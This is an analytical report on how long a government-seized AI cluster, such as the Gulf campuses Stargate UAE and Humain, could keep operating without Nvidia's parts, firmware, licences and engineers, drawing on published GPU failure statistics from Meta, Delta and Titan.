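# How long a seized AI cluster could run without its vendor

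## What a seized AI cluster is made of and what it loses

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, in which thousands of processors work together as one machine, called a cluster. The American company Nvidia designs most of the processors in clusters outside China, along with much of the networking and software around them. After the sale, it continues to provide replacement parts, software updates and engineers who know the product. Some of the largest clusters now under construction are outside the United States, in countries whose governments could one day seize them by force or decree. In this report, "the host" means such a government. The report is about how long the host could keep the machines working after Nvidia and the other foreign suppliers stopped supporting them.

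No state has ever seized a large AI cluster, so any estimate has to come from evidence about how often the parts break, who can repair them, and what the software needs. The estimate also assumes that nobody disables the chips remotely, since that would stop the cluster on the first day.

### The Gulf campuses

The Persian Gulf is the most concrete setting. The United Arab Emirates is an American partner, and using it as an example is not a prediction that it will turn on its suppliers. In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage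 faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the full campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

The 1-gigawatt part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project of G42, an Emirati AI company that the country's national security adviser controls. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco, SoftBank and Nvidia are partners, and that Nvidia will supply its GB300 chips. The first 200 megawatts were due during 2026. Then, during the war with Iran, Iranian missiles and drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the first phase is going ahead, but that officials will probably spread the rest of the campus across the country and may put some of it underground.

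The site had no computing power running as of November 18, 2026, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory. Epoch AI projects 200 megawatts for December 2026 and the full gigawatt for January 2028. Those dates are uncertain because the newest satellite image used to estimate them is a year old.

Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its plans cover many sites, and it is harder to tell what exists. In December 2025 it received at least some chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). In October 2026 it announced about 27,000 more GPUs, in up to 84 megawatts of capacity, with the first due before the end of the year. Of that capacity, 50 megawatts will serve a customer described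 only as American in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Builders have started on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* describes a working Humain cluster that uses processors from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and network equipment from Cisco.

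Megawatts are a poor guide to how many parts can break, so it helps to convert them roughly into GPUs. Humain's figures come to about 3 kilowatts per GPU, presumably including each GPU's share of cooling and networking. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold around 65,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the same 200 megawatts would provide the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading GPU of 2022. A GB300-class GPU does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, so that estimate implies about 100,000 GB300-class GPUs. A host that seized the site in December 2026 would therefore get a few halls of new machines at most, while one that waited until 2028 might get several hundred thousand GPUs.

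"Seizure" is also a slightly misleading word here. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns, or will own, the Stargate UAE chips, with OpenAI as the user, so taking over that site would mostly mean expelling the tenant and the foreign staff. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) set out plans for AWS and HUMAIN to "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI processors, so if Saudi Arabia broke with Amazon, it would lose one of the operators as well as a supplier. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that governments may have legal powers to make companies on their soil disclose data or change how they operate, so none of this requires soldiers.

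### From the chip to the building

The GPU is the processor that does the AI calculations, which mostly consist of multiplying and adding numbers in huge batches. In the GB300 generation, each GPU is two large pieces of silicon side by side, with 288 gigabytes of memory in stacks around them. The factory bonds all of this into one package, so a technician in the field can't swap out a bad memory stack like a memory stick in an office computer. If a stack fails badly, the whole package needs replacing, and usually the board under it too.

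A node is one server containing ordinary processors, flash drives, network adapters and a set of GPUs. Older designs put eight GPUs on a single board in a standalone box. The GB200 and GB300 designs use flat trays with four GPUs each. Eighteen trays slide into one rack, and copper cabling at the back connects their 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat the rack almost as a single processor. This rack-scale system is sold as the NVL72. It draws more than 100 kilowatts and produces too much heat for fans to remove, so coolant runs through metal plates on top of the chips.

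Switches and cables, together called the fabric, connect the racks into one cluster. Over longer distances, the signals travel as light through glass fiber. A plug-in module called a transceiver at each end of the fiber converts between electrical signals and light. According to NVIDIA, the first phase of Humain's build is a machine of 18,000 GB300s on NVIDIA's InfiniBand network. At 72 to a rack, that means 250 racks, with many thousands of transceivers between them. Separate storage servers hold the training data, the models, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Each model is a large file of numbers called weights.

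The cluster also depends on its building's power and cooling equipment. Transformers bring the grid's voltage down, batteries and generators cover interruptions, and pumps and chillers take the heat outside, which is difficult in Abu Dhabi in August. Brookings notes that the loss of cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline even if its chips still work. But Nvidia matters least for this equipment, because many firms around the world make pumps and transformers, and a state that runs refineries and desalination plants already employs people who maintain them.

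The cluster depends on software at every level. Firmware is stored on the devices themselves, and devices that check signatures accept new firmware only if the maker has cryptographically signed it. The driver lets the operating system use the GPU. Nvidia's libraries for mathematics and for communication between GPUs run on top of the driver. Engineers write and train models in tools such as PyTorch, which are mostly open source and run on top of those libraries. Management software assigns jobs to nodes, monitors temperatures and sets the routes through the fabric. Nvidia sells some of this software by subscription.

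CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that computing power, unlike oil, has no single point of capture. It depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centers. A host that seizes a working cluster gets the energy and the data center outright. It also gets the chips and software already in the cluster, but the supply of new chips and software remains under foreign control.

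### What stops on the day of the cut-off

| What ends | What the host still has |
|---|---|
| New parts from Nvidia and its authorized suppliers | The machines in the halls, and any spares in the storeroom |
| Warranty exchange, in which a customer returns a broken unit and receives a working one | The broken units |
| Updates to drivers, firmware and libraries | Frozen software, meaning the versions on the machines that day |
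| Licence renewals | Existing licences, until they expire |
| Foreign engineers, on site and on the telephone | Local staff, with whatever manuals and records they kept |

Nothing in the left-hand column stops a healthy GPU from calculating, except possibly licences, depending on what each product does when its term runs out. The electricity is local, and the installed driver can keep running current jobs without updates. Unless a licence stops it, the cluster should run much as before on the first day after a cut-off, provided somebody in the control room knows how to operate it. It will degrade later, as parts fail and nobody sends replacements.

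How much later depends partly on choices the host makes while it is still a customer, and the two Gulf states now have different options. Until July 2026 the UAE needed American approval for every chip, and Just Security reports that only a "first batch" had reached G42. A rule of July 14 then lifted the restrictions and gave the UAE the same export status as long-standing NATO allies. An Emirati buyer can now order far more chips than it needs and store the surplus, if Nvidia has enough to sell. The rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia.

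Skilled staff can't be stockpiled like spare parts. According to a workforce report cited by Just Security, only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's. Where people were educated is only a rough guide to whether they would stay through a confrontation with Washington, and AI talent is a wider group than the technicians who swap trays. Still, the figures suggest that the UAE, which has easier access to chips, would be more exposed than Saudi Arabia when foreign workers left.

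The American government would probably have more say than Nvidia in whether to cut a host off. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals are based on agreements between governments. A cut-off ordered by Washington could be more complete than one by Nvidia alone, because the government can also put pressure on Cisco, AMD and the firms that assemble the servers.

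### What counts as running

Ask whether a damaged cluster still runs, and the answer depends on the job.

Training a large model is the most demanding job. Engineers split the work across the GPUs, and each GPU processes its own slice of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then pool their results over the fabric, update the weights, and begin the next step together. A run repeats this many thousands of times. In the usual form of this method, called synchronous training, a single GPU that drops out stops all the others. The operators then replace or bypass the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint, losing the work done since.

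Even with equally reliable GPUs, a larger job stops more often. If each GPU causes a stop once in a time *T* on average, and the faults are independent, a job on *N* GPUs stops about once every *T*/*N*. If *T* were ten years, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 53 minutes, a job on 1,000 about every three and a half days, and a job on eight about every fifteen months.

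Training at the site can continue after a GPU dies. A synchronous job needs every GPU assigned to it, but that may be fewer than the host has. Operators can hold healthy nodes in reserve, or start a smaller run on what still works. Smaller training jobs, such as adapting an existing model to Arabic legal documents, may need only a few nodes and a few days. As hardware fails, the site first loses the ability to do the very largest runs, and the maximum run size keeps falling. That maximum also depends on the network fabric, because a thousand healthy GPUs can't work as one cluster if they are scattered behind dead switches.

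Inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, tolerates GPU failures far better than training does. Each copy of the model needs only enough GPUs to hold its weights plus some working space. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight GB300-class GPUs have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory between them, so a group of eight can run the model without any other GPUs. Humain's planned 27,000 GPUs would make 3,375 such groups. If half the groups failed, the host would answer half as many requests or make people wait longer, but the model would be as good as before.

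The Gulf states may care most about running AI applications. Just Security reports that even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over training new models. Losing the ability to train across the whole site would matter little to a host with those priorities, but it would very soon hinder one that had seized the cluster to build its own leading model.

### Scrap within months, or good for years

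Two views of unsupported hardware are in circulation, and they are a long way apart.

In response to press reports that its chips were being smuggled into China, Nvidia said that a data center cobbled together from smuggled products is a losing proposition, technically and economically, because data centers need service and support, which it provides only for authorized products. On this view, a seized cluster loses value from the first week. Nvidia knows its own products, but it also has a commercial reason to say this, since smuggling is a weak argument for tighter export controls if the smuggled chips are of little use.

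The opposite view is that an installed cluster could run for years without its vendor. Chips have no moving parts, their software is already installed, and large cloud companies write their servers off over five or six years, which they would not do if they expected to scrap them after two. Owners of older Nvidia GPUs still find paying work for them, and Chinese workshops repair boards that Nvidia would never accept for service. But most of the long-lived machines behind this view had vendor support for much of their lives, and many were simple eight-GPU servers.

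A host would inherit a cluster that the vendor's own engineers had installed, tested and tuned, whereas a smuggler has to assemble one from loose pieces and make it work without help. But the host's cluster could be harder to repair. Smugglers favor hardware that is easy to transport, while the Gulf campuses are filling up with liquid-cooled 72-GPU racks, which few people outside Nvidia and its partners have ever had to repair.

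## How often the hardware fails and how much of it stays broken

Public failure statistics can seem to support either view, because most of them count interruptions. An interruption stops a job, while a permanent failure leaves a device that won't work again without a repair or a new part. A training run can have hundreds of interruptions and finish with nearly all its GPUs working, so anyone who counts each interruption as a dead chip will estimate that the cluster can run for only months.

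*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), which describes a system for restarting training quickly, divides failures slightly differently. It separates those after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. It quotes two measurements of the first group. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the processes could fix 73 percent. Many of the machines that a restart doesn't fix need only a reset, which takes some time but uses no spares. How long a seized cluster could run depends on how much is still broken after the restarts and resets, and few operators publish that number.

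### Meta's 32,000-GPU job

The best recent count of interruptions comes from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, the job stopped about nine times a day, or once every 2.6 hours. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions.

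| What stopped the job | Times | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory stacks | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe links | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| GPU computing circuits | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Wrong numerical results | 37 | 5.5% |
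| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Flash drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Memory inside the GPU chip | 8 | 1.2% |
| Everything else | 12 | 1.8% |

These figures give a rough upper limit on how many GPUs fail permanently in a year. The estimate assumes eight GPUs per server and, unrealistically, that every GPU fault destroyed a GPU. Faults in memory stacks, computing circuits and on-chip memory caused 213 of the 678 interruptions.

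- 2.3 × 365 ≈ 840 interruptions a year per 1,000 servers
- 840 ÷ 8,000 GPUs ≈ 10.5 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs
- 10.5 × 213/678 ≈ 3.3 GPU faults a year per 100 GPUs

So the ceiling on the loss would be about 3 percent a year. The PCIe row mixes GPU faults with a firmware bug that stopped flash drives from writing data, and counting the whole row as GPU faults would raise the ceiling to about 5 percent. The table omits GPUs that fail between jobs or in a health check before a job starts, so the actual loss could be higher.

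The true loss is probably well below it, partly because a few bad machines cause many of the interruptions. At Meta, all 37 interruptions from wrong numerical results came from seven servers. Finding them took hours or sometimes days, because a GPU that miscalculates can seem to work normally.

According to NVIDIA, its last three generations of GPUs can also repair some of their own memory. After an error that the chip can't correct, it can close off the damaged region and keep running. At the next reset, it swaps the faulty row of memory for a spare row built into the chip. The job still crashes, and the statistics still record a memory fault, but the operator has nothing to replace. The number of spare rows is limited, though, and a GPU that can no longer swap out its faulty rows may need replacing.

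*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats IBM's often-quoted figure that 2 to 5 percent of nodes have a hardware failure each month, which looks much worse than 3 percent a year. But Meta's hardware interruptions, in the same units, come to about 5.5 percent of servers a month, so the two companies may well be describing the same sort of event. Li and colleagues don't say how many of the nodes needed the vendor to repair them. They also cite a rate of one failure every 7.9 hours on 1,024 GPUs, which comes from Meta's own research clusters and is about ten times as bad as the rate on the 32,000-GPU job. Interruption rates can therefore vary a great deal within one company, even while vendors still provide support.

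Meta's largest training runs used to stop more often too. Its Llama 3 run, described in 2024, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in GPU computing faults since then to fixes for particular problems and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". A host could isolate faulty GPUs with its own staff, as long as it had healthy machines to replace them.

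### How many GPUs operators replace

No operator of a large H100, B200 or GB200 fleet appears to have published how many GPUs it replaces each year. The closest substitute comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes error logs covering 895 days for Delta's 448 A100s, Nvidia's leading GPU of 2020, and 146 days for 608 H100s. The A100s logged more than 10,000 serious errors, and the operators replaced four that would no longer start. They also replaced two H100s with memory errors that the chips could not repair.

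The A100s had four replacements in 9.6 million GPU-hours, or about 1,100 GPU-years, which is roughly 0.4 percent a year. The H100s had two in about 240 GPU-years, or 0.8 percent a year. With only two replacements, the true H100 rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 percent. Delta's GPUs were busy only 40 to 50 percent of the time on average, and a cluster that trains around the clock might wear its chips out faster.

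Other evidence also suggests that few incidents end with a dead GPU. The owner of a second-hand 128-GPU cluster logged 58 incidents. Eight were permanent failures, and only one of those was a GPU. Larger studies mostly count errors. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Papka, Gropp and colleagues, 2025) uses logs from 10,693 A100s on three supercomputers to measure the time between memory errors, which is weak evidence of how many chips the operators threw away.

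However, the newer H100s at Delta had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100s, with one per 10 GPU-years against one per 32. The H100s had 24 of these errors and the A100s 34, but the H100s had run for far less time. Most of the difference in rates probably comes from memory size. Each H100 at Delta has 96 gigabytes against the A100's 40, and its time between errors per gigabyte was only 24 percent shorter. The H100s were also new, so some of their errors may have been early faults that become rarer with use. Outside the memory, the H100s did much better, with no errors on the links between GPUs compared with 1,922 for the A100s.

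If memory errors occurred at the H100's rate per gigabyte, a GB300-class GPU, with 288 gigabytes, would have one about every three and a half years. This estimate extrapolates across two generations of memory, and the newer stacks could easily be more or less reliable. At that rate, a host would have many more interruptions but not necessarily many more dead GPUs, since the recovery features handled 92 percent of these errors on Delta's H100s.

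Even a recoverable error can put a machine out of service for hours. One node at Delta was down for 19 hours after a memory error because the operators had to clear it of other work before they could reset it. Delta's nodes were available about 99.3 percent of the time. Cui and colleagues estimated that keeping a job available 99.9 percent of the time would take about 5 percent more machines than the job needs.

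### Early faults, steady faults and old age

All these rates are averages, and hardware doesn't fail evenly over its life. Engineers call the usual pattern a bathtub curve. Failures are frequent at first because of bad parts and poor connections, then settle at a low, fairly steady rate for some years, and climb again as parts wear out.

Disruptions can be frequent when a cluster's hardware is new. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly introduced AI processors from an unnamed maker. During the first phase, the team saw an average of 5.52 disruptions a day across more than 1,600 of them. At Meta's rate, a cluster that size would have about one every two days. Many of the faults had no documented error code, so the staff had to work out what each one meant. A few months later, jobs on 2,048 processors ran for more than 79 hours without stopping.

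Much of that improvement came from faster repairs. The average time to return a faulty node to service fell from 116 hours to 12. The number of machines out of service at any moment is roughly the number that fail each day multiplied by the days each repair takes. If each of Microsoft's 5.52 daily disruptions sent one machine for repair, about 27 machines would have been out at the old speed and fewer than three at the new one. A cut-off would lengthen repairs and so increase the number of machines out of service. Parts that used to arrive in two days might take two months through a middleman, and a machine that needs a part nobody can supply would stay out of service indefinitely.

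At Delta, too, most of the worst memory faults appeared during testing, before the machine opened to users. One A100 produced 99 percent of one class of memory error. A host that seized Stargate UAE in December 2026 would take over machines still in this early, fault-prone period, just as the people who know the faults were leaving. By 2028 the first halls would be past this period, but the newest would still be in it.

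The best record of hardware failures over a machine's whole life comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reports that Titan completed 92 to 93 percent of the work in its acceptance tests, when it needed to complete 95 percent. A laboratory official told Oak Ridge Today that the connectors between the processors and the GPUs had too much gold on them. The gold weakened the solder, which then cracked. Titan had about 20,000 of these connectors, each with around 100 pins.

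After the repairs, Titan had one failure every seven days, where the laboratory had expected one a day, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues (2018) in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. Failures began to climb in the second half of 2015 and peaked at an average of 12 nodes a day, when the machine had been in service for three and a half years. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, trace the fault to failing resistors on the cards that carried the GPU chips. The chips were sound, but technicians couldn't easily repair a resistor on the card, so they had to discard the whole card.

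By then Nvidia had stopped making that card. The laboratory still obtained about 9,500 replacements, some from existing stock and some newly made, but it could not replace every card. Nvidia also supplied a model that predicted which cards would fail next, with more than 90 percent accuracy at the peak. A host in the same position would get neither the replacement cards nor the failure predictions.

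Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses a mean life of 2.8 years for a Titan GPU and a failure rate of 30 percent a year. The original data suggest a much lower failure rate. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. Of the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, Min and colleagues count 4,220 that failed, or 22 percent. Dividing the failures by the GPU-years gives about 4 percent a year. The 2.8 years may be the average age of the GPUs that failed, which leaves out the much larger number that didn't.

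The 4 percent figure makes Titan look more reliable than it was, however, because the laboratory replaced thousands of cards that were about to fail. At the peak, twelve nodes failed a day, an annual rate of 23 percent. After the replacements, Zimmer and colleagues expected one failure a day among the 9,500 newer cards and five a day among the 9,188 older ones, or about 4 and 20 percent a year. A host that kept aging GPUs without replacing them should plan for the older cards' failure rate.

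Heat was the main cause of differences in reliability between cards. Cards at the top of a cabinet failed sooner and more often than those lower down. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later statistical analysis, finds the same pattern in the survival data. Ostrouchov and colleagues link failures to the details of the cooling and to how the laboratory assigned jobs. The way people use a machine also seems to matter. Oles and colleagues (2024) found strong relationships between operating patterns and memory errors on Summit, Titan's successor, which had 27,756 GPUs. A host could therefore try running its chips cooler or below full power to make them last longer, though the work would be slower and the effect on a GB300's lifespan is unknown.

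Oak Ridge found another remedy that needs no parts. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a 4,000-node job would fail about every 11 hours on old cards alone and about every 57 hours on new cards alone. So the staff changed the order in which the scheduling software assigned nodes, so that large jobs got the newer cards and small jobs got the older ones. A host could do the same using its own records.

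### How fast a stock of GPUs shrinks

During the steady years, a simple formula describes the loss. Suppose that every working GPU has the same chance of failing in the next month, whatever its age. The number lost each month is then proportional to the number still working, and the stock shrinks like this:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

Here N₀ is the number of working GPUs at the start, λ is the yearly rate of permanent failure, and N(t) is the number left after *t* years without repairs or replacements.

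| Yearly rate | Basis | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | H100s replaced at Delta | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 3.3% | Ceiling from Meta's interruptions | 97% | 91% | 85% |
| 20% | Titan's older cards | 82% | 55% | 37% |

The first two rows suggest that a seized cluster could run for years. The third is closer to a slow collapse, and a cluster can move from one row to another as its failure rate changes. If 100,000 GPUs failed at 3.3 percent a year for three and a half years and at 20 percent a year after that, about 66,000 would be left after five years and 44,000 after seven. Nobody knows whether the GB300 has a hidden defect like Titan's weak resistor, or when it would appear. Titan's operators saw no sign of theirs for more than two years.

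The formula also covers only one type of part, and it counts GPUs individually, whereas a host has to work with trays and boards. If 85 percent of GPUs still work and the failures are scattered at random, only about half of the four-GPU trays would have all four working, and only about a quarter of standalone eight-GPU servers would have all eight. Software can often use the working GPUs in a damaged server, and technicians may be able to combine two damaged servers into a good one, but neither happens automatically.

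### From faults to lost training time

Faults interrupt large training runs long before the stock of GPUs gets low, because even a fault that a restart fixes in ten minutes stops the whole run. Meta's rate is one interruption per GPU every nine and a half years, close to the ten years assumed in the earlier example. At that rate, a job on Humain's planned 27,000 GPUs would stop about every three hours. A job on 65,000 GPUs, the low estimate for the first part of Stargate UAE, would stop every 77 minutes, and one on 100,000 every 50 minutes.

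Recovering from each stop also takes longer as the job grows. Besides swapping the machine and loading the checkpoint, the operators have to reconnect all the GPUs and get through a slow first step. Reconnecting took Meta 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. At 32,000 GPUs, the job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. At around 100,000 GPUs, recovery took up to ten minutes.

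Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at that scale at 18 minutes. If each failure loses ten minutes, only 44 percent of the time is left for training. But their own daily rate implies a failure only about every 50 minutes, nearly three times as long, which would leave ordinary synchronous training 80 percent of its time. That would be wasteful but bearable. They don't explain the difference, and they call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. A larger machine may well have more faults per server, especially when it is new and spans several buildings. The figure could also come from an older projection. Kim and colleagues cite a projection of 0.23 hours between failures for 131,072 GPUs, which scales to almost exactly 18 minutes for 100,000.

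Meta's remedy was to divide about 98,000 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a full copy of the model. The groups train on different data and pool their results after every step. When a GPU fails, only its own group goes offline, and the other 11 continue. The group restarts with a replacement machine and copies the current state of the model from a healthy group. It then contributes a zero to the next pooling of results, so it catches up without the others waiting for it to redo the missed work.

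In the one full-scale test, Meta's engineers killed a group on purpose. The whole job stalled for about three minutes instead of ten, and roughly half of that came from a bug and a power-control feature that they could fix. Over an 18-minute cycle, the job trains at full strength for eight minutes and at 11/12 strength for seven, which averages 80 percent of full strength. (The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives the stated result.) On the 50-minute cycle, the same method would reach about 93 percent. Smaller tests on 256 GPUs found no significant harm to the finished model.

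To do this, Meta had to write its own software for pooling results between groups, because Nvidia's communication library expects a fixed list of members. A host wouldn't need Nvidia's help to build something similar, but it would need equally skilled engineers, preferably before the cut-off. *Leto* addresses the smaller problem of faults that leave the hardware usable, so it can't help when a GPU has died. It keeps the model's state on the machine so that a new process can take over, and it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best existing methods on clusters of up to 72 A100s.

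Without such methods, a host with aging machines would have to run smaller jobs. Suppose interruptions became three times as frequent as Meta's, a smaller difference than the one between Titan's old and new cards. A 65,000-GPU job would then stop every 26 minutes and, if each recovery took ten minutes, lose almost 40 percent of its time. A 10,000-GPU job would stop every 2.8 hours and lose at most 6 percent. Even with 60,000 working GPUs, the host might do best to run six separate jobs of 10,000 GPUs each.

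## Drivers, firmware and licences after Nvidia withdraws

Nvidia wrote much of the software needed to restart jobs, reset GPUs and move work off bad nodes. Most of it would keep running after a cut-off because it can start without Nvidia's permission. The exceptions are some management products and the software that splits one GPU among several users. Without updates, undiscovered faults in the software would be a longer-lasting problem, because only Nvidia can fix many of them.

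| Software | Works offline? | What enforces the licence | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on GPUs, switches and controllers | Yes | Signature checks block changes but not continued use | It keeps starting |
| Ordinary driver and CUDA libraries | Yes | Contract | They keep running |
| AI Enterprise | Yes | Contract, except for virtual GPUs | It keeps running, without support |
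| Virtual GPU software | With a local licence server or file | Software | CUDA slows after 20 minutes and stops after 24 hours |
| UFM fabric manager | Yes, with a licence file | Software | Two months' grace, then restricted functions |
| Base Command Manager and Mission Control | Probably | Software, for at least one function | Unclear |

### Signed firmware

Firmware in a data center GPU runs on several small processors that start the GPU and manage its power and memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that these GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. (Hopper is the H100's generation.) To sign a file, Nvidia uses a secret key to calculate a number from the file's contents. The GPU checks that number with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one bit of the file has changed.

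The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes what happens each time a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts:

1. A security processor inside the GPU starts from code in permanent memory, which nobody can rewrite.
2. The driver tells this processor where in the server's memory to find a firmware file, and passes on the file's signature.
3. The security processor checks the signature and starts the firmware.
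4. That firmware checks and loads a larger program, which manages the GPU from then on.

The A100 has a more complicated start-up, but it also verifies its firmware after every reset, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*.

The GPU loads its firmware inside the server, without contacting Nvidia, so a cut-off wouldn't stop installed firmware from starting. The host would still have to preserve the firmware files, because some of them are loaded from the server's storage at every start.

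Signing does stop the host from changing the firmware. If local engineers found a bug in it and knew how to fix it, they still couldn't install their version, because only Nvidia can sign it. Writing a new driver wouldn't help, because every driver has to give the GPU Nvidia's signed firmware. This includes nova-core, an open-source driver in the Linux kernel, which uses the start-up sequence above.

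The same dependence extends well beyond the GPU. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* covers the DGX H100 and H200, Nvidia's own eight-GPU servers. Their updatable parts include the CPUs, the GPUs, the switches between the GPUs, and the management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff control the server remotely. BlueField network cards have their own processors. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the cards check each stage of their start-up and halt, or enter a special state, if a check fails. NVIDIA's *BMC and eROT Upgrade Process for BlueField-2* shows that the card's management controller also takes a signed firmware file.

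The firmware files are small. For the switch trays in a GB200 rack, Nvidia lists packages of 65 megabytes for the management controller, 17 for the start-up firmware and 11 for a programmable chip. A complete archive for every type of device in the cluster would probably fit on one laptop. But customers get Nvidia's firmware from its support portal, and the host would presumably lose access to that portal on the first day. The host would then have only the versions that the previous operator had kept.

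### When a missing update hurts

Most firmware updates fix minor problems. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists fixes for occasional hangs in server management, problems collecting debugging records and instability in the management controller, but none for the motherboard's start-up firmware. A site that missed this release would suffer little more than occasional inconvenience.

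Harvard University had a more serious fault. Harvard FAS Research Computing's *A100 GPU issue*, a log of the incident, begins with a warning that an Nvidia bug might be causing A100s to fail. Nvidia's monitoring command ran slowly, returned an error or found no GPUs, and jobs on the affected nodes could fail. Staff installed the recommended driver update, but it didn't help, and they then worked with Nvidia on a fix. In the meantime, they marked each stuck node, waited for its jobs to finish and rebooted it. Firmware updates solved the problem. The incident lasted about 41 days, according to the log.

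During those 41 days the A100s stayed open to users, the fault had become infrequent, and the log lists no GPU that needed replacing. Without Nvidia, Harvard would presumably have had to keep rebooting nodes for as long as it used the A100s. That is bearable on a university cluster, where many people run small jobs, but it would disrupt a large synchronous job far more.

Rebooting doesn't cure every firmware fault. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues blame the firmware bug that made flash drives read-only for a growing number of drive failures. Faults in PCIe devices, which include these drives, had been negligible in the previous version of the job.

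Meta's automated systems found the affected servers and removed them. A host could do the same for a while, but it would eventually need corrected firmware or different drives. Flash drive firmware normally comes from the drive's maker, so the host would need that company's help as well as Nvidia's. Flash drives are much easier to replace than GPUs, though, because many firms make them and a technician can swap one quickly. The worst case would be a bug that depends on a drive's age, because thousands of drives installed in the same month might fail at about the same time. Salpekar and colleagues don't say whether Meta's bug worked that way.

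The host's firmware version would depend partly on luck. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that, in one security mode, version 1.6.0 of the firmware for Hopper boards might make a GPU drop off the server's internal connection during start-up. Version 1.7.0 avoids the fault, but a site stuck on 1.6.0 would have to do without that mode or put up with the failures. Nvidia also doesn't support downgrading from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier on systems that use these security features, so a host that combined boards from different servers could have trouble getting them all onto the same version.

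An early seizure would also freeze the GB300's firmware while it probably still had many undiscovered faults. By 2028, Nvidia would have had two more years to fix the faults customers reported.

### The driver and the CUDA libraries

Nvidia's driver consists of open kernel modules and a closed part. The kernel modules work inside the operating system and control the hardware directly. Nvidia publishes their source code with every release, under licences that let anyone change it. The H100 can use either these modules or an older closed version, but Blackwell GPUs, including the GB300, work only with the open ones.

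Linux changes over the years, and a kernel module written for one version often won't work with a much later one. With the source code, good local programmers should be able to adapt Nvidia's modules, so the host could replace an aging operating system without a new driver from Nvidia.

The closed part includes CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its GPUs, and the firmware for the GPU's own system processor. Spiria's *Nvidia frees its Linux drivers* (2022) noted that both would stay closed when Nvidia opened the kernel modules. All the parts also have to match, and according to NVIDIA, a customer can't run kernel modules built from one release with CUDA software from another. So the host could repair the open part, but it would have to keep the closed part as Nvidia left it, including any bugs.

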